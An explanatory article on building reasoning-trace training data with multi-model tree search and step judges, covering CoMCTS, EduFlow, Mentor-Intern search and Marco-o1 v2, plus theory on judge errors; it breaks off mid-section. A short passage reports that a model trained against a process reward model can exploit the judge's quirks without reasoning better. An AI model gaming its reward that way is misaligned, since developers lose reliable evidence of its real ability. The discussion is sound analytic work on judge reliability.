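# Multi-model tree search with a judge: how step-checked reasoning traces are made, what the judge misses, and whether the traces improve reasoning

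## Reasoning traces, judges and tree search

Multi-model tree search with a judge uses large language models to produce step-by-step solutions. Several models propose next steps, a judge (usually another model) scores each proposal, and the search drops the steps that the judge marks as wrong. Developers then train a further model on the remaining solutions. The method's usefulness depends on which errors the judge catches, and on whether a model learns to reason better from checked solutions than from unchecked ones.

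### Traces and how a student learns from them

A reasoning trace is the written chain of steps by which a model gets from a question to an answer. Take this question: a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls and then bakes 8 more; how many rolls are there now? A correct trace might run:

> 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
> 36 − 20 = 16 rolls.
> 16 + 8 = 24 rolls.

Each line here is a step. The boundaries between steps are a convention, and one sentence per step is common. As a rule of thumb, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests making a step small enough that a model can produce varied candidates for it, and big enough that somebody can tell whether it helps.

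The model that developers afterwards train on the traces is the student. The simplest way to train it is supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Fine-tuning takes a question *x* with its trace *y* and adjusts the student's internal weights so that the trace becomes more probable. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, the quantity to raise is

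$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

where the sum runs over the *n* tokens of the trace. The tokens of the question do not count towards it. After many such examples the student tends to write out similar steps when it meets a new question.

The formula does not distinguish true steps from false ones. If a trace contains the line "3 × 12 = 38", training makes that line more probable along with the rest, so any filtering has to happen beforehand.

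### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The cheapest filter is an outcome check: compare the final answer with a known correct one and keep the trace if they match. Here is a trace that it would keep:

> 3 × 12 = 38 rolls.
> 38 − 20 = 18 rolls.
> 18 + 8 = 24 rolls.

The first step comes out 2 too high and the last 2 too low. The errors cancel, and the answer is right.

Solutions with a correct final answer fairly often contain a wrong step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to read model solutions to grade-school word problems. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step. They also trained two versions of their own 70-billion-parameter model, one on its own traces, selected by checking their final answers, and the other on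 solutions written by humans. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%), but 19.8% of the first version's correctly answered solutions contained a wrong step, against 11.4% of the second's. The readers disagreed a good deal, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

An outcome check also lets through more bad chains when faulty reasoning can easily reach the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR* that a model will be right about 20% of the time on a five-option multiple-choice test, whatever its reasoning. But in their long-addition task, faulty working nearly always produced a wrong sum.

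A step check judges each step given the question and the steps before it. In the trace above, it should stop at the first line. The second line is harder to judge because its subtraction is correct, 38 − 20 = 18, but it uses a wrong number from the first line. Uesato and colleagues handled such cases by asking annotators to mark only the first major mistake, and counted every step from there on as incorrect.

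Step scores commonly come from one of three sources. The first is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model given the question, the steps so far and an instruction to check the latest step. It writes a short critique, from which a developer can learn why a step failed. If the search needs a number, Xiao and Zhu suggest using the model's probability of answering "Correct" as the score.

A process reward model is given extra training solely to score steps. That training needs labelled examples, and human labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues ended up with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after discarding about a fifth of their data as unreliable. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) constructed the labels automatically instead and found that they correlated strongly with human ones. The distinction between this kind of judge and a prompted one has since become less clear. For example, *PRO-Step*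 (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 system that writes out its reasons before it labels a step.

Developers still have to turn the step scores into a verdict on the whole trace. Xiao and Zhu give two options, the lowest score and the average. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86, so only the minimum of 0.05 reveals the bad step.

Rollouts score a step without anyone having to read it. A model writes many completions from a given prefix, meaning the steps up to some point, and the score is the share that reach the known correct answer. This measures whether the prefix leads to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the prefix is correct. In the baker problem, a prefix that begins "3 × 12 = 38" will sometimes still end in the correct answer, 24, because a later slip cancels the first or because the model notices the error and starts again. A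 sound first step on a very hard problem may score near zero because the model cannot finish the solution. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) counts a step as correct if any branch below it reaches the right answer, so one lucky completion would be enough to mark "3 × 12 = 38" as correct.

A prompted judge and a process reward model both predict whether a step is right. A program can sometimes determine this by computing the answer, as a calculator would for 3 × 12. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasizes this difference because a learned judge can be gamed and its verdicts are hard to inspect. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained directly to score well with a process reward model can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. But most steps in ordinary prose contain nothing a program can compute, so developers have to rely on a judge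 for those.

### Searching a tree of steps

With step scores in hand there is no need to wait for a finished trace. A search can check each step as it appears and build only on the good ones. For the baker's question, part of the tree might look like this:

- Question: 3 trays of 12 rolls, 20 sold, 8 more baked
  - 3 × 12 = 36
    - 36 − 20 = 16
      - 16 + 8 = 24
    - 36 + 8 = 44
      - 44 − 20 = 24
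  - 3 × 12 = 38
    - 38 − 20 = 18
      - 18 + 8 = 24
      - 18 + 8 = 26

Each node in the tree represents a prefix, which is the question plus all the steps leading to that node. The branches below it are candidate next steps proposed by one or more generators. Pruning a step also removes the subtree below it. If the judge rejects "3 × 12 = 38", both chains below it are removed, including the one an outcome check would have kept. In practice, the search would never have generated those chains, which saves computation. The two remaining chains are correct and differ only in whether the baker sells before baking again.

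Yao and colleagues tested this kind of search on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, both proposed the equations and rated each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search kept the five best partial solutions at each step. It solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, against 4% for GPT-4 writing a single chain. Extra computation explains only part of that gap, since counting a game as solved if any of 100 single chains was correct raised the score to just 49%. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, so there was a lot to gain from discarding bad beginnings.

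Keeping a fixed number of candidates per level is a blunt rule, because a step that looks mediocre at first never gets a second chance. Monte Carlo tree search lets results accumulate and steers by them. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo, the Go program, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, recount. The algorithm repeats a cycle of four operations:

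1. Selection: start at the question and walk down the existing tree, mostly along branches that have done well so far but sometimes along ones with few visits.
2. Expansion: at the end of that walk, add one or more new candidate steps.
3. Simulation: estimate how promising the new prefix is, classically by a rollout to a final answer.
4. Backpropagation: carry the result back up to the question, updating the record of every prefix on the path.

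In the baker's tree, completions below "36" would mostly end in 24 and those below "38" mostly in 26. After a few cycles the search would explore the first branch almost exclusively, even if it never pruned the second. Versions for language models often add a judge so that the search can compare unfinished solutions without completing each one.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

The judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong step and a false rejection when it cuts a correct one. Theory papers call these soundness errors and completeness errors, respectively. The two kinds of error damage the training data in different ways.

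When the judge accepts a wrong step, the generators build further steps on it, and if the chain survives to the end, the student trains on all of it. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar problem using an outcome check rather than a judge. When they made the sampling more random to collect more traces, more of them reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning. On addition problems, the model's written working then gradually became meaningless, and its progress stalled.

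A false rejection removes valid reasoning from the data. A judge might reject "36 + 8 = 44" because the story mentions the sale first, which would remove one valid chain but leave the other to represent the question. Hard questions are more likely to disappear altogether, since perhaps one chain in dozens is correct, and their chains also tend to be longer. If a judge wrongly cuts 5% of correct steps, each independently, a correct chain of three steps survives 86% of the time, and one of twenty steps only 36%. The data can therefore end up with too few of the hard questions, from which a student has most to learn. Reading the surviving traces would not reveal this, because all of them may be sound.

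STaR is a rough analogue. Its model learned nothing from questions it failed, so those questions dropped out of the training set and improvement eventually stopped. Zelikman and colleagues tried to recover these questions by giving the model the correct answer as a hint and asking for a trace that led to it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the share of training questions in use rose from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school mathematics, the hints recovered few questions and accuracy barely rose, from 10.1% to 10.7%. The hinted traces differ from ordinary ones in more than the questions they cover, so the results are only suggestive evidence about the effect of missing questions.

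### Origins

The main ideas date from 2022 and 2023. STaR, in March 2022, set up the basic loop, in which a model writes traces for many questions, an outcome check keeps those with correct answers, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way nearly matched a model 30 times its size on CommonsenseQA. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of outcome supervision (feedback on answers) with process supervision (feedback on steps). Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to harder mathematics in 2023, and much of the later work on process reward models builds on theirs. Tree of Thoughts, also in 2023, added branching search, but Yao and colleagues used it only to answer questions and did not train a student on the results. Later systems such as ReST-MCTS\* used tree search to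 collect traces and then trained a student on them.

### Why use several generators

In these early systems, a single model usually proposed all the steps in a given search. This is a weakness because every sample comes from the same learned probabilities. A model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again, so a hundred more samples may repeat the same mistake in different words, and pruning cannot help if no candidate is right. Xiao and Zhu note that as a search grows, its paths become less varied and it uses computation on redundant ideas. More random sampling restores some variety but has the drawback that Zelikman and colleagues found.

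Adding a second model can also make the proposed steps more varied. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes searches in which several models coordinate, debate or specialize, partly to get around the limits of a single model. A model with different training may propose the right step where the first keeps going wrong. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which is not guaranteed if they learned from much the same text.

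## How the multi-model search pipelines work

The developers of a multi-model search have to decide which models propose steps and which judge them. In collective Monte Carlo tree search, the same four models do both. EduFlow uses a separate process reward model as the judge. In Mentor-Intern Collaborative Search, small models test a prefix by trying to answer the question from it, and in Marco-o1 v2, one model comments on another's work. All of these except Marco-o1 v2 handle questions with pictures, so their generators are multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The search would work the same way on text alone.

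### Collective Monte Carlo tree search

Huanjin Yao, Jiaxing Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced collective Monte Carlo tree search (CoMCTS) in *Mulberry*. They used four models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. At least two of these are small, since the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They ran the search on about 260,000 questions, most of them involving charts, documents, geometry or word problems.

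Each round of the search uses the four operations of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, but selection comes last and the other three work differently.

Each round begins with expansion, in which every model receives the question and the steps down to the current node, then completes the solution through to a final answer. In the first round, the current node is the question. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search typically adds one step per round, while CoMCTS adds four whole paths, one from each model. In later rounds, a model often continues from steps that another model wrote. In the baker's problem, one model might write "3 × 12 = 36" and another might write the rest of the chain.

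Next comes scoring, which takes the place of rollouts. Each of the *K* models in the group rates every new node, given the question and the steps before it, and the node's score is the mean of the ratings:

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}_{\text{eval}}, Q, \text{Parent}(s), s).$$

Here π*ₗ* is the *l*-th model, *Q* is the question, Parent(*s*) is all the steps before *s*, and the prompt is an instruction to evaluate the step. The search keeps a node if *R*(*s*) is at least *t*, and otherwise cuts it and everything after it. The Mulberry team set *t* to 0. The finished traces have 7.5 steps on average, so four paths of that length would give about 30 nodes and about 120 ratings in the first round.

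A *Mulberry* poster for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference shows a geometry example. An altitude WU divides a triangle into two right triangles, and the task is to find the length of ZU. One candidate step, (3x − 6)² = WU² + (x + 6)², applies Pythagoras' theorem correctly. Another, WU² = (3x − 6)² + (x + 6)², treats the altitude as the longest side of the right triangle, although it is one of the two shorter sides. If the group notices the mistake, it discards everything built on the second equation in that round.

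The surviving nodes then update the record of the nodes above them. Every node has a value *V* and a visit count *N*. Working upwards from the ends of the new paths, the search sets

$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{N(s)\,V(s) + \sum_{s_l \in \text{Child}(s)} R(s_l)}{N(s) + n(s)}, \qquad N(s) \leftarrow N(s) + n(s),$$

where the sum runs over the new surviving children of *s*, and *n*(*s*) is their number. The value is therefore a running average of the children's scores. "Visit count" is a slightly misleading name, since *N* goes up by one for each surviving child and not each time the search passes through the node.

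Finally, the search selects a starting point for the next round. It takes the surviving node with the highest upper confidence bound,

$$\text{UCB}(s) = V(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\hat{s})}{1 + N(s)}},$$

where *ŝ* is the parent of *s*. The first term favours nodes with a high value. The second is a bonus for nodes that have few visits of their own under a parent with many, and the constant *c* sets its weight. Because the paths ran all the way to an answer, the selected node may lie several steps down, for example just before the point where a path went wrong. The next round starts there, and no model has to write the sound beginning again.

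The search continues until it finds a chain with the correct final answer or completes 20 rounds, which allows at most 80 paths per question. A chain therefore has to end in the known answer as well as survive the scoring.

Questions without a correct chain stay in the pool. In the Mulberry algorithm as written, the group's models then train on the traces found so far, and the search runs again on the remaining questions with the updated models. This gives hard questions another chance to enter the data.

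### One round in numbers

The paper doesn't give the rating scale or the value of *c*. A threshold of 0 can cut something only if ratings can be negative, so the following example assumes a scale from −1 to 1. It also assumes *c* = 1.

Suppose that a node has *N* = 2 and *V* = 0.5, and that a round adds three candidates below it, with mean scores of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5. The search cuts the third. The node's count rises to 2 + 2 = 4, and its new value is

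$$V = \frac{2 \times 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25}{4} = 0.5.$$

The bad candidate did not affect the value. If it had counted, *V* would have dropped to 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. So a node's value reflects how good its surviving continuations look, but not how many the search cut. A prefix from which most models go wrong can have as high a value as one from which they all go right.

Now compare the two surviving children. Let each start with a value equal to its own score, and assume that the steps later added below the first child also score 0.75, so that its value stays the same. The parent's count stays at 4, because steps further down do not add to it. The second child has no visits, and its bound is 0.25 + √(log 4) = 1.43. The first child's bound falls as its visits increase:

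| Visits to the first child | Bound of the first child | Bound of the unvisited second child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.430 | 1.427 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.43 |

After one visit, the first child is still well ahead. After two it is barely ahead, and after three the search switches to the second child, even though the group rated that one much lower. The timing of the switch depends heavily on the constant *c*. With *c* = 0.5, the first child would stay ahead for more than 40 visits, a large number for a search that writes at most 80 paths.

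Mulberry summarizes its method as choosing only among leaves, the nodes with nothing below them, but its formula covers every surviving node. The example follows the formula.

If counts start at zero, a node with one surviving child has *N* = 1. Since log 1 = 0, that child gets no bonus. Most nodes in the middle of a newly written path are only children, so the search ranks them by value alone.

### The generators as their own judge

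In CoMCTS, the models that write the steps also rate them, and there is no separate judge. One of the four ratings of each step therefore comes from the model that wrote it.

On the assumed scale, a step stays in the tree if the model that wrote it rates it at 1, even if each of the other three models rates it at −0.33. A step can also stay when one model detects an error in it and rates it at −1. If the other three each rate it at 0.4, the mean is still 0.05.

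The argument for this arrangement is that models struggle to recognize their own errors but can spot each other's fairly easily. However, the same team report in the *Mulberry* code's README that smaller models often failed to produce useful verdicts and larger ones sometimes put the error in the wrong place. They recommend using larger models or giving the small ones better prompts. Models with 7 and 11 billion parameters had half of the votes in the team's own group.

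The researchers also acknowledge that some chains contain obvious errors but still reach the correct answer. Neither the ratings nor the outcome check removed these chains, and the researchers could not afford to have people check every step.

The same division of labour is also used outside data production. In *Collaborative Beam Search* (Xu, Ren and Zhang, 2025), several models both propose and verify steps while answering a question.

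### Turning rejected steps into reflection passages

A search tree contains wrong steps next to right ones, and the Mulberry team put some of the wrong ones to use. For each step on the correct chain, they look at its siblings (the other candidates under the same parent) and pick the one with the lowest upper confidence bound. They then choose one step of the chain at random and put its rejected sibling in front of it, with a sentence of regret in between. Applied to the baker's problem, this gives:

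> 3 × 12 = 38 rolls.
> The previous reasoning step is wrong and let's rethink it again.
> 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
> 36 − 20 = 16 rolls.
> 16 + 8 = 24 rolls.

These traces are meant to teach the student to notice a wrong step and recover from it. Mulberry used only 15,000 of them, about 6% of the number of questions, to avoid too much reflection in the data.

The training formula for these traces treats the wrong step like any other, so the student model is trained to write "3 × 12 = 38" as well as to correct it.

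A correct step can also have a low bound. In the baker's tree, "36 + 8 = 44" and "36 − 20 = 16" are siblings, and both are valid. If there is no worse sibling, this rule selects the valid alternative, and the student is trained on a trace that labels a correct step as a mistake.

The correction also always comes immediately after the error. In practice, a wrong step may only become apparent several steps later, when some number turns out to be impossible. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a related method that uses a task validator to identify failed branches and turns them into explicit examples of recovery. It draws on a theory in which a model that has gone wrong should go back to the longest prefix from which it can still complete the solution, which may be many steps earlier.

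The Mulberry poster shows one full reflection trace. The question is whether a slice called Medium Orchid is the smallest in a pie chart, and the correct answer is yes. The rejected step ranks the slices and puts Medium Orchid third from the bottom. After an admission of a mistake, the trace restarts with a plan to find the slice, compare it visually with the others, determine whether it is the smallest, and check that no other slice is smaller. It then gives the answer yes.

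The new steps list things to do, but none gives the result of a comparison. They contain no false statements, so a judge that looks for errors has no grounds to cut them. But the answer does not follow from them, and training a student model on such a trace would expose it to steps that look like a check but don't carry one out.

### A separate process reward model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed *EduFlow* for school science questions. Its search closely follows CoMCTS. A pool of models proposes candidate steps, the search drops the low-scoring ones, and the formulas for *V*, *N* and the upper confidence bound are nearly the same. EduFlow differs in its judge, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters called EduPRM.

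The search prompts EduPRM to judge whether a candidate step is acceptable and scores the step by the probability of the answer "Yes", averaged over several readings. It discards candidates that score below a threshold τ, whose value Zhu and colleagues do not give.

They trained EduPRM on 420,000 annotated examples from three sources:

- For 150,000 examples, GPT-4o took a reference solution and inserted an error of a known type into a particular step.
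- For 120,000, small models wrote solutions and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, marked and explained the errors.
- The other 150,000 came from the tree search itself. EduPRM thus learned partly from the kind of traces that it would later judge, and some other judge must have guided the searches that produced the first of them.

Each step in these examples has a label and a short explanation. The label is either "correct" or one of eight kinds of error, such as misreading the picture, misunderstanding the problem, misapplying a formula or miscalculating. These labels are more informative than a mean rating because a developer can use them to see which kinds of error the search is removing.

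Each step also has a role, which can be to caption the picture, summarize the task, set out a sub-task, do ordinary thinking, self-reflect or give the answer. One of EduPRM's error labels is for steps that don't fulfill their role, such as a caption that doesn't describe the picture. That label might catch the empty comparisons in the pie-chart example, which a search for false statements alone would miss.

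After the search, Zhu and colleagues apply a second filter. They keep a chain only if every step is labeled "correct", and then drop chains with low overall confidence or a failed self-reflection. A single false rejection is therefore enough to lose a sound chain.

To limit easy questions in the data, they removed those that models answered correctly more than 70% of the time and those that models could solve without the picture. They also prioritized questions on which EduPRM's step scores varied a lot between sampled solutions. This should bring in harder questions, but EduPRM may also be least reliable on them.

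The prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for labelling steps contains the question and the solution but no reference answer, so the labelling model has to determine what is correct on its own, which is difficult. On K12-PEBench, a test of step checking in school subjects, EduPRM reached an accuracy of 54.69%, about the same as the 54.89% of Qwen2-VL-72B, a model ten times its size. A chain whose steps are all labelled "correct" may therefore contain errors.

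### Testing a prefix on smaller models

In *Enhancing Step-by-Step and Verifiable Medical Reasoning in MLLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rate each step by how useful it is to weaker models, because they considered it arbitrary to ask a strong model for a rating. They used this method, called Mentor-Intern Collaborative Search, to make training data for a medical model called Chiron-o1.

The generators, called mentors, are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The six interns are three small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, each running at two temperatures, 0.3 and 1.2. A higher temperature makes the sampling more random.

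Each round has three stages:

1. Every mentor writes a complete solution from the current prefix. The search takes only the next step from each, which gives three candidate prefixes.
2. All six interns try to answer the question from each candidate prefix. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares their answers with the true one and outputs only "Yes" or "No". The score of the prefix is the share of correct answers, so if four of the six interns are right, it is 4/6, or 0.67.
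3. The prefix with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next round. If two are level, the search prefers a step from a mentor whose steps it has not yet chosen.

The search stops as soon as all six interns answer correctly. If several prefixes achieve this in the same round, the search multiplies each mentor's scores over the rounds and prefers the mentor with the highest product. If every candidate scores zero, the search stops and counts as a failure, and the question goes back for another search. Otherwise it ends at a depth of four. Sun and colleagues reason that a complex medical problem takes about four to seven steps, so a chain that still does not help the interns by that depth is probably poor.

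The score is a form of rollout, but in a normal rollout the same model writes both the prefix and the completion. If that model is strong, it might reach the answer despite a bad prefix, whereas a small model presumably depends more on the prefix for guidance.

The drawback is that the mentors' prompt contains the correct answer, along with an instruction to "approach the task as if the answer is unknown". A mentor can thus write a step that hints at the diagnosis without justifying it. The interns are not shown the answer, but they continue from the mentor's step, so they would pick up the hint and answer correctly, and the step would get a high score. In the baker's problem, "the baker ends up with 24 rolls" would score highly as a first step.

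The prompt also gives the mentors written findings from the clinical case, including an analysis of the images, and instructs them to present these findings as if they came from the images. A trace may then report a small lesion that the mentor took from the text and would not have detected in the image. The statement is true, but the student learns to assert such findings whether or not it can detect them.

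Guessing also affects the score. Sun and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write 8,328 questions from the clinical cases, in three styles. Questions in a patient's voice call for an answer of yes, no, or insufficient information. When the correct answer is yes or no, an intern that guesses between the two will be right about half the time, so a worthless prefix could score around 0.5.

In the method's formula, an intern writes out the remaining steps and then the answer. But the printed prompt asks for only the final answer, so the intern's output doesn't show how it used the prefix.

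Steps don't have to reach a minimum score, apart from the rule for three zeros. A flawed step can go through because the two alternatives were worse, while CoMCTS or EduFlow could cut all three. Sun and colleagues compensate for this afterwards by checking how the best score changed from round to round. They flag a trace as low quality if the scores never rise, stay at zero, or rise and then fall. This check catches steps that confuse the interns, but it would miss a series of increasingly obvious hints, because those also make the scores rise.

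### One model thinks, another reflects

In *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline for text questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the ordinary thinking steps and Llama3.1-70B-Instruct writes the reflections on them. The pipeline uses two models because a model that has made an error may fall back into the same pattern when it tries to correct itself.

As in EduFlow, each node has a role. There are seven roles, and nodes in all of them except plain thinking begin with a fixed phrase. A sub-task node opens with a sentence about breaking down the task, and a double-check node with one about checking the requirements. The opening of a reflection node includes the words "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again". Yin and colleagues wrote several templates for the order of the roles, and the search picks among them at random so that the chains differ in structure.

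In the simplest template, the chain goes from a sub-task to thinking to an answer. Fixed rules, not a language model, then check the answer. If it is correct, the search outputs the chain. If it is wrong, the search moves to a reflection node, where the second model looks for the mistake and either starts a new line of reasoning or proposes another answer. A reflection can also send the search back to an earlier node, from which the first model writes its thinking again. This repeats until the answer is correct or the search reaches a preset limit.

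The answer check also supplies the reward for the tree search, which uses an upper confidence bound much like the one in CoMCTS. No step gets a separate score, so a wrong step can remain in a chain that reaches the right answer, whether a later reflection corrected it or nobody noticed it. Unlike those in Mulberry's reflection passages, the corrections here respond to an attempt that actually failed, and the reflecting model can explain the failure.

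Neither model sees the true answer, but the procedure leaks information about it. Since a wrong answer triggers the reflection, the second model can infer from the opening phrase that there is an error to find. On a multiple-choice question with five options, four different wrong answers would leave only the right one. The search could then return a chain in which the model's last reflection merely rationalizes the remaining option. This is much less of a problem with free-form numerical answers.

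Yin and colleagues turn the results into two kinds of training data. For supervised fine-tuning, they take chains with a correct answer and prefer the longest. The second kind is for direct preference optimization, which trains the student to favour a good response over a bad one to the same question. The good response is the shortest correct chain, and the bad one is a chain with a wrong answer that shares as little of its beginning as possible with the good one. Many common questions were so easy for the generators that the search produced few or no wrong chains, and therefore few pairs.

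### Verifiers and judges in 2026

Some pipelines from 2026 combine a tree search with a separate verifier but use a single generator. In *Reasoning Matters* (2026), one fine-tuned model proposes each next step for a question about an image, and the search limits the candidates per node. The same model then completes the chain, and a verifier guides the search by scoring the finished chain on its agreement with the image, its logic and its final answer.

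This verifier has more evidence than a judge given only a prefix, because an early misreading of the image often becomes obvious later. But it scores the whole chain, so, as with other rollouts, a step's score depends partly on the completion that follows it. Sampling more completions from the same prefix would reduce this effect but take more compute.

*PRISM-MCTS* adds a memory shared by all branches of the search. A process reward model assesses the steps, and the memory collects successful strategies and fallacies so the search can avoid repeating one branch's mistakes in another. Its developers present it as a way to improve reasoning when answering, not as a source of training data.

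Tree search can also produce training data for the judge. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a search that generates many reasoning paths for each question and sorts them by length and correctness. A judge then trains on pairs of these paths, learning to prefer the better one. Varying the length seems sensible, because a judge trained only on long correct solutions and short wrong ones could learn to reward length.

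### The four multi-model pipelines compared

In this table, "true answer" means the known correct answer to the question.

| Pipeline | Who proposes steps | Who judges | Who sees the true answer | What the search or later filtering removes | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMCTS, by Yao, Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | The same four models, by mean rating | Not among the judges' inputs in the formula; the search uses it to recognize a correct chain | Steps with a mean rating below 0, and everything after them | At a correct chain, or after 20 rounds |
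| EduFlow, by Zhu and colleagues | A pool of multimodal models | EduPRM, a separate process reward model | Not included in the printed labelling prompt | Steps scoring below τ; later, any chain with a step not labelled correct | At a complete chain, or at maximum depth |
| Mentor-Intern Collaborative Search, by Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Six interns, by how many answer correctly; DeepSeek-V3 matches the answers | The mentors and DeepSeek-V3, but not the interns | All but the best of three candidate steps; later, traces whose scores develop badly | When all interns are right, when all candidates score zero, or at depth four |
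| Marco-o1 v2, by Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3.1-70B reflects in words; rules check the answer | Neither model, but a wrong answer triggers reflection | No individual steps; chains with a wrong answer serve only as negative examples | At a correct answer, or at a preset limit |

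## What theory says about an imperfect judge

A short probability calculation gives a first estimate of how many wrong steps a search with a judge accepts. Theorists have also studied harder cases, where developers must train the judge from examples, its scores are slightly inaccurate, or the search can undo a step.

### The accepted-step formula

Suppose that a proposed step is right with probability *p*. The judge accepts a right step with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *s*, so its false rejection rate is 1 − *c* and its false acceptance rate is *s*. After each rejection, the search asks for a new proposal, until the judge accepts one. Of all proposals, a share *pc* are right and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*s* are wrong and pass. An accepted step is therefore right with probability

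$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)s}.$$

With *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, this is 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875. The probability that all eight steps in a chain are right is then 0.875⁸, or 34%. Without a judge it would be 0.7⁸, or 6%. The table compares other judges at *p* = 0.7.

| Judge | Accepted steps that are right | Eight-step chains right throughout | Proposals per accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 6% | 1.0 |
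| *c* = 0.9, *s* = 0.3 | 87.5% | 34% | 1.4 |
| *c* = 1, *s* = 0.3 | 88.6% | 38% | 1.3 |
| *c* = 0.9, *s* = 0.1 | 95.5% | 69% | 1.5 |
| *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.03 | 97.5% | 82% | 2.8 |

The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is right by *c*/*s*, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 1 in the first example. Eliminating false rejections raises this factor only from 3 to 3.3, while cutting false acceptances to 0.1 raises it to 9. If a judge already accepts most right steps, the purity of the data therefore depends almost entirely on false acceptances. False rejections mainly add computation. The judge in the last row rejects half of all right steps and still produces the cleanest chains, but it needs twice as many proposals.

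That holds only if the search can keep generating proposals. Suppose it stops after ten at a hard step where *p* = 0.1. If each judge checks all ten, the one with *c* = 0.9 accepts at least one right step in 61% of cases and the one with *c* = 0.5 in only 40%, so the strict judge would lose more of the hard questions.

Developers usually can't set *c* and *s* separately, because a stricter threshold lowers both. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this trade-off and the generator's coverage (roughly, how well its proposals include the good answers) together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

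The minimum requirement for a judge is low. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, study a model that checks its own steps and retries after a rejection. They prove that, with unlimited retries, checking increases the share of correct answers if and only if the rate of rejecting right steps and the rate of accepting wrong ones add up to less than 1. In the notation above, this means *c* > *s*, so the judge only has to be more likely to accept a right step than a wrong one.

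### Hard steps and hard questions

The formula unrealistically assumes that the rates are the same at every step and that errors are independent. At a step with *p* = 0.1, the judge with *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3 accepts 9 right proposals and 27 wrong ones out of every 100, so only 25% of the proposals it accepts are right.

If a chain has one such step at *p* = 0.1 and seven at *p* = 0.786, the average stays at 0.7, but the probability that the whole chain is right falls from 34% to 14%. Average accuracy per step can therefore make the data look much cleaner than they are.

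The judge's rates may also change with difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that judge accuracy varied with task difficulty and that forecasts that ignored this were biased.

Searching for longer doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar applies the same formula to whole solutions and shows that more samples make the judge more likely to accept a solution, but don't raise the share of accepted solutions that are right. Suppose the generators solve a question 1% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. One attempt produces an accepted solution 6% of the time, and a hundred attempts almost always produce one. Either way, an accepted solution is right only 15% of the time.

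A bigger search can therefore add hard questions with mostly wrong solutions to the training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about iterative training on mathematics. The weaker the model is on a problem, the larger the share of false positives among its accepted solutions, and drawing more samples gives these solutions more chances to enter the data.

An outcome check helps considerably. Suppose 10% of chains with at least one wrong step still reach the correct answer. In the first example, 34% of chains are right throughout, and another 6.6% contain a wrong step but pass the outcome check, so 84% of the chains that pass are right throughout. Without the judge, the outcome check alone would give 38%. If 20% of chains with a wrong step reach the correct answer, as might happen on a five-option test, the figures fall to 72% with the judge and 23% without it.

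### Why more votes can make things worse

An unreliable judge can be asked several times, or several judges can be asked, and the majority verdict taken. If errors were independent and each vote had *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, a large enough panel would accept nearly all right steps and almost no wrong ones.

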